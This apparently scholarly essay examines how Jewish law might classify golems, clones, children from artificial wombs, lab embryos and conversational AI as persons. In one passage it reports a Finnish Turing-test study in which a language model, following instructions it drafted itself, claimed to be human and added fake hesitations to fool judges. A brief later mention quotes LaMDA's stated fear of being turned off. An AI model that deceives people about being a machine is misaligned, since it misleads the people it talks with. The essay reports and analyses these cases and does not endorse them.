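The argument starts from how a clone is made. The Talmud counts a father, a mother and God as partners in every human being. Loike and Steinberg add a midrash according to which, after Adam and Eve, there was to be no man without woman, no woman without man, and neither without the divine presence. A woman who cloned herself using her own egg would have a daughter made by a technician rather than conceived with a man.

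Isaiah Horowitz exempted artificially created animals from the laws of slaughter because they did not come from reproduction. If the same reasoning applies to people, a clone has the same legal status as a golem.

Ullman (2003), in *Cloning #2*, answers a reader who asked whether a clone has a soul. He reports that some people say it does not, because it is like the golem of the Prague legend. He rejects the comparison, as do Loike and Steinberg, who list the questions that would follow if it were right: whether anyone could kill a clone without penalty, whether a Jew could marry one, and what status its children would have.

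The label could do harm even if no rabbi endorsed it. Broyde's *Cloning People and Jewish Law*, written within months of the announcement, discusses the fear that society would treat clones as less than human and use them as slaves, experimental subjects or sources of organs. He thought a rabbinic authority might reasonably ban cloning until people learned that clones are human beings.

The sayings about parents are weak support for the argument. They describe how people normally come into the world, without denying that someone who arrives in another way is a person. They may prove little even as an objection to cloning because, as Loike and Steinberg observe, the Talmud may only be describing the preferred method of reproduction.

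### Human cells and a human mother

Loike and Steinberg find two differences between a clone and a golem. A scientist makes a clone from human cells by biological means, while the maker of a golem recites divine names over dust. Unlike a golem, a clone is also born to a woman.

Joseph Rosen denied that a golem had any existence in Jewish law because it was made by miracle. His argument does not apply to a clone made by nuclear transfer, which uses natural means.

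The two authors cite Ashkenazi's responsum 93 on the importance of birth and take from it the rule that an organism is human if a human female delivered it. This is the converse of Ashkenazi's own rule, but the difference does not matter for an ordinary clone, which grows in a womb and so satisfies both. His justification for destroying a golem would not apply to such a clone.

Bleich applies the views of several authorities on the golem to human clones. Because a clone would be able to think and speak, he concludes that Samuel Eidels, Gershon Hanokh Leiner and Tzadok ha-Kohen would certainly consider it human. The Hida's view seems harder to apply, because he held that no human being can make a creature that reasons. Bleich replies that a clone undoubtedly would reason, so the Hida would have to regard it as God's work with human help, like any other child.

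This argument starts from a limit on human power and treats the creature's intelligence as evidence that God took part. It would also apply to any other manufactured being that could reason, although Bleich uses it only for clones.

Other authorities gave the golem the status of an animal or of nothing at all. Bleich argues that even on their view a clone is human, because it has a human progenitor, whereas the golem came from dust. He takes the legal rule from Elchanan Wasserman, a twentieth-century Talmudist. In writing on the dietary laws, *yozei*, "what comes out", is the principle that a product shares the status of the thing it came from. Wasserman held that this principle also applies beyond food. By that rule, a clone of a sheep is a sheep and a clone of a human being is human.

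Broyde thinks stories about golems have no bearing on a child that a woman carries and gives birth to. Solomon, in *Sexual issues in Jewish law*, says the same of genetically engineered children and quotes a Reform responsum in support, so the conclusion does not depend on an Orthodox view of the sources. In *Cloning People*, the law-review version of his analysis, Broyde classes cloning as a form of assisted reproduction, like artificial insemination and surrogate motherhood.

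### Whether cloning is allowed

The writers disagreed much more about whether anyone should make a clone. Broyde found no prohibition that cloning necessarily breaks. He thought a man who could have children in no other way would fulfil the commandment to procreate, or at least its rabbinic counterpart, by cloning. Bleich thought the commandment requires a child from both male and female reproductive cells, so a man who cloned a cell from his cheek would still be obliged to have children.

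Bleich also inferred that producing animals without sex is not wrong in itself, since the Talmud reports without criticism that Hanina and Oshaya made a calf each week. He did not extend this permission to human cloning, mainly because the procedure might injure the child. He did not think infertility justified the risk, since a cloned child, like an adopted one, would meet an infertile couple's need without curing their infertility.

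He made an exception for saving a life. If a child with leukemia needed bone marrow and no relative matched, he would allow the parents to clone the child to obtain a perfect donor. Broyde also approved, and described this as two good deeds, having a child and saving another. Neither of them treated the new child as merely a source of tissue. Broyde says a person can donate marrow as a moral act, perhaps even an obligatory one, which would make little sense if the donor were a thing.

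Loike and Steinberg wanted research to continue but asked that nobody implant a cloned embryo for at least a few years. They report that Yosef Shalom Elyashiv, a leading Israeli authority, told them cloning would conflict with the Torah's view of the parents' role.

A clone would be a person even if cloning were forbidden. Broyde gives the example of someone who assaults a man to get his cells and then clones him. The assault is forbidden, but the child is fully human, just as a child conceived through rape is.

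### Who the parents are

Rosenfeld raised the question of a clone's parents in 1977, twenty years before Dolly. He named three possibilities: the woman who bears the child, the donor of the nucleus, and the donor's own parents. The donor's parents are candidates if the clone is thought of as the donor's twin, born later. A couple could then acquire a new child after they had died and their heirs had divided the estate. Rosenfeld wondered whether the heirs could stop their brother from cloning himself.

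Broyde rejects the theory that a clone is his cell donor's twin, because Jewish law defines siblings by a shared parent, not by shared genes. Suppose identical twin brothers each clone themselves. All four are genetically alike, but it would be strange to call the clones brothers of each other and of their uncles. Broyde considers each clone the son of the man who supplied his cell, which makes the two clones first cousins.

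Broyde considers the woman who bears a child to be its mother. His proof is a case in the Talmud (Yevamot 97b) in which a woman converts to Judaism while pregnant with twins. Conversion severs family ties, yet the twins count as brothers through her. Broyde concludes that birth alone made her their mother, because any genetic tie no longer counted after the conversion.

If the donor of the nucleus is a man, Broyde calls him the father. A female donor's status is harder to determine when another woman carries the pregnancy. Bleich suggests that the donor may be a second mother, and Broyde would at least treat her as a possible mother, so the child could not marry her close relatives.

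When a woman clones herself and bears the child, a different problem arises because there is no man to be the father. Loike and Steinberg consider whether the father could be her own father, who supplied half the genes, or the woman herself, who would then be both father and mother. They find no precedent for either. Jewish law does recognize people without a legal father, such as converts, but Loike and Steinberg doubt that the comparison is close enough to settle the matter.

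Whether the child is Jewish depends on who counts as its mother. If a Jewish woman gives birth to a clone whose nucleus came from a non-Jewish woman, the child is Jewish if birth determines motherhood, but not if genes do. Loike and Steinberg suggest conversion if both women count as mothers. Broyde, citing Bleich, reports that Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, one of the foremost authorities of the last century, also advised conversion when a Jewish and a non-Jewish woman both had a claim to be the mother, because the child's status was in doubt.

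These writers disagree about a clone's family relationships, but they all take for granted that it is a human child. That is why they debate which relatives a clone may not marry, a question nobody debates about a golem.

### A child who was never in a womb

An ordinary clone hardly tests the birth requirement, because a woman gives birth to it. A child grown in a machine from a single cell to full term would be a better test, though Broyde called this science fiction when he wrote. A machine that took over from the womb partway through pregnancy would not raise the same problem, because the fetus would at least have begun to form in a human being. Broyde holds that if a fetus is moved after it has implanted, or on most opinions after forty days, the original woman remains its mother.

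If Ashkenazi's reading of Genesis 9:6 is right, killing a child who had never been in a womb would not be bloodshed, because the child would not be "a man within a man". This would be so even if the child had human genes, looked like other children and could talk.

The best defence of his reading against Leiner's objection about Adam was that everyone born since Noah has had a mother. The case also removes that defence. Once machines gestate children, his reading of the verse excludes living people, and a defender has to accept that result or give up the reading.

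None of the writers on cloning accepts it outright, but they avoid it in different ways. Loike and Steinberg come closest to leaving it open. They say that the status of a being formed outside a woman's womb, or inside a cow's, "might have to be re-evaluated". Their caution is unsurprising, since they had just used responsum 93 to show that clones are human. Loike did not keep this position, since according to Navon, the tests Loike later proposed with Tendler count a child grown from human cells in an incubator as human.

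Bleich extends his rule about descent to artificial wombs, so a child that grows from human tissue is human wherever it grows. The same reasoning would presumably cover an embryo that scientists assembled from stem cells without an egg or a sperm, because the cells still come from a person.

His one reservation is that the child's killer might escape punishment, and he refers the reader back to his discussion of Genesis 9:6. If he means that the verse could limit only the law given to Noah, then only a non-Jewish killer could escape punishment this way. The exception would also affect only the penalty, so the child would still be human and the killing would still be wrong.

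Bleich thinks that a chimpanzee embryo cloned from a chimpanzee's cell would be human if a woman carried it to term, because under his rule the mother who gives birth determines the species. A human embryo carried by an ape would be only doubtfully human, since authorities have never settled whether the other parent counts. They have the same doubt about the offspring of a stag and a ewe. Bleich concedes that these conclusions may be counterintuitive.

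They also mean that a human embryo would have a more secure status after nine months in a machine than after nine months in an ape. The reason must be that an ape, unlike a machine, has a species to pass on. This is consistent, but it shows how much weight Bleich still gives to birth when there is a mother of any kind.

Broyde treats birth from a human mother as the simple definition of a human, and looks for a further test only when a creature does not meet it. He finds that test in a passage of the Jerusalem Talmud about a creature with an animal's face that reads from the Torah. He reads the passage to mean that one judges such a creature by what it does, and adds that doing differential equations would serve as well as reading Torah. On this reading, a clone grown wholly in a machine would be human because it would have a human mind.

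This relies heavily on a passage that Rosenfeld took as a reduction to absurdity. Bleich cites the commentary *Pnei Moshe* for a related view, that the exchange means such a creature could not survive long enough for the question to arise, in which case the passage provides no test.

Broyde's approach has a more serious problem, which is that a completely incapacitated clone grown in a machine might not be human, as he acknowledges in a footnote. If two children were grown in machines from the same man's cells, and one was healthy while the other would never be conscious, the law of homicide might protect only the healthy one under Broyde's test. If a woman had carried them, it would protect both. Bleich's rule protects both in either case, so it seems to fit better with what most people would want to say about them.

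Even if everyone agreed that the child from the machine was human, its parentage would be uncertain. Broyde thinks it might have no mother in Jewish law, or that all the donors might count as doubtful parents. If it had no mother, it would probably have to convert to be Jewish.

The law would also need a substitute for the moment of birth. A fetus gains the full standing of a person when it emerges from its mother, whereas a technician would choose when to remove a child from an artificial womb. It would be odd for the child's standing to depend on that choice, but any earlier point, such as the stage at which the child could survive outside, would give it more protection than a fetus of the same age in its mother's womb.

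### Embryos in the laboratory

Embryos created in a dish by in vitro fertilization are a much more common kind of being outside the womb. If a doctor transfers one and a woman gives birth, the child's status is no harder to determine than a clone's. It is harder to determine whether people may discard an embryo or use it for research. At least three arguments suggest that doing so is not homicide, and they are easy to confuse because they lead to the same conclusion about a five-day-old embryo.

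The best-known argument depends on the embryo's stage. The Talmud (Yevamot 69b) describes an embryo as "mere water" until the fortieth day. The passage concerns whether a priest's widowed daughter, who may be pregnant, can eat food reserved for priestly families. Although it was not written as a rule about killing, it directly states what an early embryo is, and it applies in a womb as well as in a dish.

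Another argument depends on where the embryo is. Gerald Wolpe, a rabbi and writer on bioethics, told JTA that embryos have "no halachic position outside the mother's womb" (*Jewish law doesn't ban cloning but experts warn it's still not kosher*). This view has a basis in Rabbi Ishmael's reading of Genesis 9:6, which extends the law against murder to a fetus inside its mother. An embryo in a dish has not been born and is not inside its mother, so neither the ordinary law nor his extension clearly covers it.

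Wolpe's argument depends on where the embryo is now, not on where it formed, so it does not rely on responsum 93. On Ashkenazi's reading, an embryo in a dish is unprotected because it did not form inside a human being.

The arguments lead to different conclusions as the embryo grows. A fetus that has spent eight months in a machine is far past forty days, so the argument from stage no longer applies. It is still outside a womb, so Wolpe's argument, taken literally, would continue to exempt it until whatever counts as its birth. Ashkenazi's would exempt it for its whole life, because nothing that happens later can change where a person was formed.

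Responsum 93 is therefore a poor foundation for embryo research. Its only basis for permitting research on a cluster of cells is a principle that would also exempt the killing of an adult. Someone who wants to allow the research but protect the adult has good reason to rely on the embryo's stage of development instead.

Bleich keeps the questions separate. Among laboratory embryos, he applies the golem literature to those that would go on to develop in an incubator, as in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Elsewhere he calls the cloning of tissues and organs for treatment "entirely salutary". The procedure he describes takes stem cells from a cloned embryo in its first days. He treats whether it is proper to destroy that embryo as a separate issue, and when he mentions it he refers to the embryo's very early stage, not to the absence of a womb.

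None of the three arguments shows that destroying an embryo is permitted, since an act can fall short of homicide and still be forbidden.

### How the birth requirement narrowed

The writers on cloning accepted Ashkenazi's rule that the law protects everyone formed in a womb but, with varying confidence, dropped its exclusion of everyone else. They treated birth as one way to show that a being is human, but not as a requirement for the law's protection.

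The later writers had a strong motive to reject a rule that would let someone kill a clone. Everyone expected a clone to be a child like other children, so people would have doubted the rule before they doubted the child's status. Ashkenazi had the opposite motive, because he was explaining why a revered sage had done nothing wrong. Unsurprisingly, each found a reading that suited his case, though the later writers also had the better textual arguments.

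The change is not a ruling. Broyde calls his analysis preliminary, and Loike and Steinberg leave the final decision to the leading authorities of the generation. No court or congregation has had to decide the status of a clone, and a child from an artificial womb may be a long way off.

Descent from human cells mostly replaced birth as the criterion for personhood, but it is still a criterion of origin. It includes the clone and the child from an artificial womb, and still excludes the man Rava created, because he came from dust. Only Broyde's test of what a creature can do helps the case of a being with no human cells. He needed the test for a single hypothetical clone, but it would apply equally to anything else that could study Torah.

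## What a machine's speech proves

Broyde was considering a clone grown in a machine when he proposed judging a creature by what it does. Three decades earlier, in *Religion and the Robot* (1966), Azriel Rosenfeld had asked whether an intelligent computer could be human in Jewish law. Computers at the time could play a good game of checkers and hold simple conversations on a few subjects. Rosenfeld thought an intelligent one was a long way off but possible.

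### Rosenfeld's intelligent computer

Rosenfeld defined "intelligent" using a test that Alan Turing had proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a computer that pretends to be a human being. In Rosenfeld's version, the computer is intelligent if the interrogator cannot detect the deception "no matter how long and how ingeniously he tries". He used the word "robot" for any machine that could pass this test. He expected robots to demand the vote and union hours, and to claim free will and an immortal soul. Nobody can detect a soul by physical means, so he saw no scientific reason to reject a robot's claim to have one, and he looked for a religious reason.

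Rosenfeld thought Jewish tradition used a similar test. It divides the world into the silent (minerals), the growing (plants), the living (animals) and the speaking (*medaber*, human beings). Since a parrot can talk, he took "speaking" to mean having both intelligence and speech, the two qualities Rashi names, and observed that this is close to Turing's definition.

His legal argument begins with the principle that anyone with human parents is human, whatever their form or intelligence. In a rare dissent, the seventeenth-century authority Jacob Hagiz suggested that someone who kills a deaf-mute or a mentally incompetent person might not be culpable, because such people resemble others only as an ape does. Hagiz was uneasy about this, since a deaf-mute has at least some understanding. The *Mishnah Berurah* rejected his suggestion and treated both killings as capital crimes.

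The remaining question was whether human parents are also necessary. Emden, the Hida and several others had looked for further reasons why Rava's man could not join a quorum. Rosenfeld noticed that none of them gave the obvious reason, that he had no human parents. Nearly all of them said he was not intelligent. Rosenfeld inferred that a golem able to converse with Rabbi Zeira might well have counted as human.

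This is only suggestive. These authorities were explaining one creature, whose most striking feature was his silence. They were also answering Ashkenazi, who had raised the possibility that the man was his maker's offspring, and they could exclude the man without disputing that. Ashkenazi did mention formation in a womb when he discussed bloodshed, but Rosenfeld took that to affect only the death penalty. Oddly, a robot would then be human even though no court could execute its killer.

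In a second essay, from 1977, Rosenfeld set aside Joseph Rosen's argument from miracle because it does not apply to anything made by natural means. But in the passage Rosenfeld translates, Rosen also objects that the golem is not a "harmonious construct" and is neither man nor animal. He seems to mean that its ingredients never combined into one new thing the way flour and water do in bread. If so, this objection, unlike the argument from miracle, might apply to a computer assembled from separate parts.

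Rosenfeld concluded that "virtually all the authorities agree" that an intelligent golem would be human in all respects. His own survey does not support a claim this strong, since he had said only that Eidels "might" agree. Bleich's later caution about what these authorities would have said seems better justified.

Rosenfeld's 1977 essay also takes up a problem that no golem had posed: how to count individuals when several identical computers run the same program. He wrote that each computer should be a distinct individual, and that turning one off could amount to killing it even if a perfect recording of the program survives. He reasoned that a copy of a dead person would likewise be a new person, not the original brought back. Because Rosenfeld counted individuals by computer, his rule gives no clear answer when one computer carries on many conversations at once, as happens with today's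 AI systems.

### Goldfeder's threshold

Mark Goldfeder, an Orthodox rabbi then at Emory University, argued from behavior in 2014. A chatbot named Eugene Goostman had just persuaded a third of a panel of judges that it was human, by posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy. Goldfeder wrote for CNN that from a practical legal perspective robots "could and should be people". He explained how this might work in Jewish law in an interview, The Forward's *Should Jewish Chatbot Count in Minyan?*

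He starts from what he calls the simple definition of a human, which is birth from a human mother or at least human DNA. When a creature does not meet this definition but has human characteristics and does human things, he follows the Jerusalem Talmud's passage about the Torah reader with an animal's face and holds that one should examine the context. If something looks and acts human "to the point that I think it might be human", Jewish law might consider it human.

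He adds that someone who sees what appears to be a human being may not start poking it to see whether it bleeds. Jewish ethics, he says, is often about the person acting rather than the one acted upon, so it is better to err on the side of caution.

The first argument treats behavior as evidence of what the creature is. It has the same weakness as Broyde's test, since both rely on the same disputed passage. The second argument concerns how a decent person responds to appearances, so it would apply even if the creature were only an elaborate puppet. It could require people to treat a robot carefully, but it would not make the robot a person.

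Both arguments also depend on people not knowing what the creature is. Goldfeder had in mind a robot that could walk among people unsuspected, which he thought was about thirty years away. A chatbot has no human appearance, and people who use one usually know it is a machine, so its fluency gives them no reason to suspect it is human. Fluency could support the case for its personhood only as evidence of something else, such as understanding or consciousness.

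When the interviewer asked Goldfeder whether he would count a robot that came to his office and asked to join the minyan, he answered, "Not necessarily." He also described the whole discussion as theory, not practical law.

### Rabbi Zeira as an interrogator

Goldfeder remarked that Rava's man apparently could not pass the Turing test. Dauber, in Sapir (2023), calls the story "a Talmudic Turing test", and Navon says that Rabbi Zeira was essentially using one. As in a Turing test, Rabbi Zeira spoke to a being of doubtful status and drew a conclusion from the response.

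*Talmud and the Turing Test* (2012), an essay written for the centenary of Turing's birth, argues that Rabbi Zeira's test only superficially resembles Turing's. It compares the story with Judges 12, where the men of Gilead make fugitives say "shibboleth" and kill those who pronounce it "sibboleth". The Gileadites also test speech, but to identify members of an enemy tribe rather than beings that can think. On this account, Rabbi Zeira was testing the purity of the man's makers. The essay relies on Idel, who thinks only medieval readers connected the golem's silence with a missing power of reason or a missing soul.

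The *Bahir*, an early kabbalistic work that Leiner cites, supports this reading. In Rosenfeld's translation, the man would have answered if not for "your sins". His silence is therefore evidence about Rava's righteousness. It can also be evidence about the man, since a maker's failings can leave defects in what he makes. Leiner drew both conclusions. The responsa on the golem also came after the medieval change that Idel describes, so the story's original point matters less to the legal argument than to the argument's history.

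The comparison has other weaknesses. Turing's interrogator questions a human and a machine without knowing which is which, while Rabbi Zeira spoke to one being and may have known what it was. Turing was also interested in how well a machine could talk, whereas the Talmud records only that the man did not reply. The story does not show whether one sensible word would have saved him.

The most important difference is logical. Suppose that every person has at least the inner capacity for speech. A being that lacks this capacity is then not a person, but a being that speaks may not be one either, just as a doctor may not be a surgeon even though every surgeon is a doctor. Treating speech as proof of personhood requires the further premise that *only* persons can speak. Apart from parrots and Balaam's donkey, people had little reason to question that premise until they built machines that could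 converse.

### Machines that people take for human

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) describe a Turing test they ran in Finnish in May 2026. Each judge typed questions that went to both another participant and the language model ChatGPT 5.2, and saw the two answers together. After each pair, the judge guessed which answer was the human's, rated their confidence and gave a reason. Judges had to ask at least three questions but had no time limit, and the games lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

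The researchers had expected the judges to detect the model, partly because it had presumably learned from far less Finnish than English. But in 36 completed games, only 17 judges finally chose the human, while 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but in the 23 exchanges where they gave this reason, they were right in only 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6.

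The model had some help from instructions, which it had drafted itself, to say it was human if anyone asked and to include small hesitations and inconsistencies. The software also gave it the length of the human's answer. Moreover, 36 games are too few to rule out that judges do somewhat better than chance.

Other experiments have given different results. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, found that judges did no better than chance at telling three suitably prompted AI systems from humans in short conversations. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, set no time limit, and only one participant mistook the older model GPT-4 for a human.

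Rosenfeld's standard is stricter than any of these, because it allows the interrogator unlimited time and ingenuity. In the Finnish games, judges who looked for known weaknesses of language models seemed to do better than those who looked at style, though the numbers were too small to be sure. An expert might do better still. So it is unclear whether any existing system is a robot in Rosenfeld's sense.

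Segersven and Henttonen regard the test as measuring whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community, and they do not conclude that the model thinks. The test is rather like the one in the Book of Judges, because the Finnish judges were looking for a shibboleth and the machine could produce it.

### If only a soul can speak

An Argentine Jewish writer observes in Perfil's *El golem no contestaba* that the old criterion has been reversed. If Rabbi Zeira spoke to a chatbot today, he would receive a friendly, well-written reply. What that reply would prove depends on why one thinks Rava's man was silent and whether his silence mattered.

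A machine's speech, however fluent, would prove nothing under Ashkenazi's reading of Genesis 9:6, which makes birth the test of whether a killing is homicide. Jewish Journal quotes Levine's broader summary that no artificial life form counts as a human life "unless and until it issues from a human womb".

Emden would find the chatbot harder to dismiss, because a machine that can explain a page of Talmud is unlike a trained dog. He could still cite the kabbalists who said the golem had only an animal's vitality, but they were describing a body that someone had brought to life through Sefer Yetzirah. A computer lacks even that vitality, so some Chabad writers consider it less human than a golem.

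The reply would be most awkward for Eidels and the Hida, who traced speech to a soul that no human maker can supply. Their theory provides the premise that the Turing comparison lacks, which is that only a being with a human soul can speak. If a machine speaks, it follows that the machine has a human soul. Someone who accepts the theory but rejects this conclusion has to say that the machine does not really speak.

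### Words and what lies behind them

Writers in the Chabad movement take that position, based on a teaching of Sholom Dovber of Lubavitch, who led the movement in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Hasidic teachers had asked why tradition calls human beings "speaking" and not "understanding", when some people cannot talk and some animals can. Sholom Dovber answered that "speaking" refers to koah ha-dibbur, the capacity for speech, which gives thoughts their shape, letters and words.

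Speech in this sense reveals something hidden in the speaker. Sholom Dovber traced such speech to the essence of the soul, deeper than the intellect, and this explains why two people with the same thought express it differently. Chabad writers conclude that AI can produce words but cannot replicate this power.

The theory explains well why a mute person is a speaker and a parrot is not, but it does not show whether a machine is more like the mute person or the parrot. A listener can know that a machine's words reveal nothing only by already knowing that it has no soul, and the theory gives no way to learn that from the words. Tzadok ha-Kohen of Lublin's theory of speech had the same fault.

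A machine's sentences about hopes and fears are weak evidence that it has any. As The Jewish Press' *Grappling with the AI Golem* (2026) explains, these systems learn from massive amounts of data and predict what should come next. People write constantly about their hopes and fears, so a system that learns to continue such writing will produce similar sentences whether or not it has hopes and fears of its own.

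The essay goes too far when it calls AI "a fancy random number generator". Knowing how a system selects each word does not rule out understanding in the system, just as knowing how nerve cells fire does not rule out thought.

In Israel National News' *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch*, Aharon Harel, an Israeli rabbi who heads a yeshiva, says that an AI system's apology for an error is not genuine humility. He has seen AI make plenty of errors, including citing responsa that do not exist. When people ask him a legal question, he fears giving a wrong answer, and he thinks no machine can have the reverence for Heaven that lies behind that fear.

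In a January 2026 column, Yuval Cherlow responded to an online account that someone had created entirely with AI for a rabbi who did not exist. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Раввин Юваль Шерло*, he calls the machine only a "golem", without human responsibility or an inner world. He would still let people use it as a kind of study partner.

Both men were discussing who may decide Jewish law, and most human beings are not qualified to do that either. But Harel's example of the apology applies beyond legal rulings. An apology requires regret as well as the right words, so something could produce the words without apologizing. The same is true of promises, thanks and prayers, so a transcript can show that the words were right but not whether anyone meant them.

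### Navon's criterion

Navon equates the human soul with human-level consciousness and makes this the criterion for being a person. He understands the capacity for speech as an "inner speech" that expresses consciousness, so a mute person can have it, and a machine can talk without it. He calls present AI systems "mindless", so by his criterion they are not persons, but a machine with human-level consciousness would be.

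Navon accepts that conversation cannot distinguish a conscious machine from one that is not conscious. Turing realized that his test could not verify subjective experience. Researchers have since devised many tests for consciousness, but Navon reports that their value remains in question.

This makes it hard to explain why Rabbi Zeira relied on a conversation. Navon proposes that Rabbi Zeira either perceived the capacity for speech supernaturally or already knew that someone had made the man. Neither explanation helps a person who is talking to a chatbot, because the first requires an ability that other people lack and the second means that Rabbi Zeira had learned the answer some other way. If Navon is right, the story illustrates his criterion but doesn't show how to apply it.

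The lack of a test is also a problem for Navon's claim about present machines. If nobody can establish that a machine is conscious, it is hard to see how anyone could establish that it is not. The argument about training only explains why fluent conversation is poor evidence of consciousness; it is not evidence that consciousness is absent. I think Navon can fairly say only that a chatbot's conversation gives nobody good grounds for regarding it as a person, not that it isn't one.

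He worries about mistakes in both directions. People who wrongly treat machines as persons may form one-sided attachments to them, avoid human relationships because they seem too messy, or even sacrifice human beings for the sake of machines. People who wrongly deny that a machine is a person may hurt, enslave or murder it. When there is reasonable doubt, he thinks people should act strictly.

Mordechai Lightstone, a Chabad rabbi, warns in Jewish Insider's *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (2026) that when people ascribe emotions, consciousness and soul to AI, "we risk transforming a sophisticated instrument into an idol". This is a serious religious reason to be careful about what one says of a machine. But it does not show that the machine lacks consciousness, because people can also worship a conscious person, as some have worshipped kings.

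### Starting somewhere other than the golem

In *AI, Golem and Not-So-Silly Questions* (The Jewish Link, 2025), Rabbi Gil Student expresses frustration that Jewish discussion of AI begins, and often ends, with the golem. He points out that a golem is a physical thing made by mystical means, while AI is code, and that nobody alive has seen a golem. He thinks the larger question is how to live with beings that fit none of the law's categories. He finds it hard to accept that people could lie to them, steal from them and kill them without consequence.

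Student finds a precedent in Elchanan Wasserman's discussion of the resurrection. Wasserman suggested that righteous people who return to life in the messianic age will be exempt from the commandments, because the Talmud says the dead can no longer fulfil them. They would live alongside Jews who still had to keep every law. Wasserman did not discuss whether they would also be exempt from prohibitions, and Student cannot imagine that Moses and Aaron would be free to steal or eat cheeseburgers.

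For golems and AI, Student turns to Nissim Gaon, an eleventh-century scholar from Tunisia, who held that some laws bind without a command because reason alone reveals them. Student suggests, as a preliminary idea, that these laws might bind any reasoning being and might also forbid people to harm such a being, since society would otherwise fall into chaos.

The proposal has the advantage that no one has to detect a soul. But it applies to "a reasoning being", so someone still has to decide whether a machine reasons or only produces the sentences that reasoning would produce. The appeal to social order could protect a machine that does not reason, but it would not make the machine a person, because social order also requires rules against destroying property, such as other people's cars.

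## Life, free will and commandment as grounds for excluding machines

Gil Student complained that Jewish discussion of AI begins with the golem, and it often still does. Eliezer Simcha Weiss, who represents Israel's Chief Rabbinate to the Vatican, opened his address there on AI with Judah Loew and the golem of Prague, as he recalled in *The Illusion of Algor-Ethics* (The Times of Israel, 2026). He urged the Church to think of AI as more like that golem than like the Tower of Babel, according to the Not In Heaven podcast episode *Do AI rabbis dream of electric herring*.

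Weiss compared machines to the golem to warn about the dangers of technology. As a claim about status, the comparison gives machines too much credit, because a golem was alive and a machine is not. Some writers would exclude a machine from personhood for that reason, however well it talked. Others would exclude it because it has no soul, cannot choose, or is not bound by the commandments.

### Less alive than a golem

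Jacob Emden thought the golem was alive in the way an animal is, and he gave it the status of an animal. A program is not alive, so it seems to rank lower, with tools.

The difference between an animal and a tool matters on the Sabbath. The Torah tells Jews to let their animals rest, but Nevins explains that they need not rest their tools, so a water mill started on Friday may go on grinding grain. The Jewish Press mentions versions of the Prague legend in which Loew destroyed his golem because he feared it would desecrate the Sabbath. If the golem had the status of an animal, Loew would have had to let it rest, but a program would be more like the mill.

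Nevins also uses another Sabbath case to rank machines below animals. Under a Talmudic rule, a traveller who is still on the road when the Sabbath begins should put his purse on a donkey rather than hand it to a deaf-mute, an insane person or a child, because they are people and the donkey is not (Shabbat 153a). Nevins adds that the same reasoning must apply even more strongly to a machine. But the people and the donkey are all alive, so the rule does not distinguish between them by whether they are alive. The case helps to rank a machine only if one already knows that it is not a person.

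Someone who judges by capacities can reply that the material does not matter. None of the authorities who excluded Rava's man counted his being alive in his favor, and when Cordovero said that a golem had "mere life", he meant that it lacked everything important. If reason or moral understanding makes a person, it is hard to see what living tissue adds. Weiss traces the word "robot" to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, whose robots are made of an artificial living substance. The argument from life would exclude a metal robot but not one of Čapek's, even if both had exactly the same thoughts.

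Jewish philosophy also allows for minds without living bodies. In *What Artificial Intelligence Teaches Us about What it Means to be Human*, a 2023 essay in Jewish Action, Netanel Wiederblank of Yeshiva University quotes Maimonides's description of angels as "form without body". If angels are alive in some higher sense, then "life" no longer means biology, and it is unclear how anyone would know that a program lacked it.

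A narrower version of the argument is that destroying a machine cannot be homicide, because a thing that is not alive cannot be killed. Wiederblank's essay opens with Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 published a conversation in which the chatbot LaMDA said it had "a very deep fear of being turned off". Google fired him, and most academics thought the program was only imitating people. Suppose a later program really had such a fear. Azriel Rosenfeld thought that turning off an intelligent computer could amount to killing it. That seems doubtful if someone can turn the computer on again, but deleting every copy of the program would be much closer to killing. The program's lack of biological life may affect which acts would kill it, but does not show that none could.

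The best version of the argument is about bodies. Nadav Berman Shifman, whom Nevins quotes, writes that people sense the world and come to understand good and evil through the body, which also makes them vulnerable and open to punishment. Flesh might matter, then, because a being that nothing can hurt may not understand what is wrong with hurting someone. But this is a claim about which capacities require a body, and it would not apply to a machine that somehow acquired those capacities without one.

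### Souls that only God can give

According to the argument from the soul, only God gives souls, so no engineer can make a machine that has one. Nevins writes that "intelligence can be manufactured, but not the soul", and that without a soul artificial life is never quite real.

Like Cordovero's argument about the golem, this one needs a further premise, that God will not supply a soul either.

In the 1950 paper that proposed his test, Alan Turing considers the theological objection that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to men and women but not to animals or machines. He replies that this limits God's power. God could give a soul to an elephant if he wished, though one might expect him to do so only if the elephant also acquired a brain good enough for the soul to use. Turing says the same of machines, whose builders, like parents, would only be providing a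 home for a soul that God creates.

Turing did not believe any of this, and said that theological arguments did not much impress him. He was showing that the theologian's conclusion did not follow even from the theologian's own premises.

Turing's view resembles Meir Abulafia's view of the golem, but the two men set different conditions. Turing expected the soul to depend on a suitable brain, which a skilled engineer might build whatever his character. Abulafia required the maker to be perfectly righteous. Any machine that a company is likely to build might meet Turing's condition but would almost certainly fail Abulafia's.

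Jewish tradition teaches that God is a partner in the making of every child, so a believer has a reason to expect a soul in a baby. No comparable teaching covers computers, which gives the believer grounds to presume that a machine has no soul, although the presumption could be wrong. This is a better reply for the theologian than insisting that God cannot ensoul a machine. Wiederblank's claim is about as strong when he says that a chatbot "presumably" lacks a soul.

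Cohen, an Israeli social worker, is more certain. In his opinion piece *Parenting, prayer and AI*, he writes that AI has no "spiritual based soul" and so will never be able to pray. He calls his discussion speculative but does not present this claim as a guess.

### Executing and choosing

Wiederblank thinks AI has complicated the objection, often made, that a machine cannot have free will because it only does what its programmers told it to do. He considers the objection under one of seven accounts of the image of God, that of Sforno, who identified the image with free choice. His example is Delphi, an online system that gives verdicts on moral questions. Delphi learned from more than 1.7 million human moral judgments, and nobody entered its answers in advance. Wiederblank points out that children also learn right and wrong largely from other people.

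He then divides free will, following Maimonides, into the ability to determine what is right and the ability to choose between good and evil. He thinks a computer could conceivably do the first. The second involves seeing two options, feeling torn, and then choosing freely: "to be free is to sometimes choose what is right, but not always". He says present AI cannot do this and would need more than a small improvement to do it, but that it would be foolish to predict that no machine ever will.

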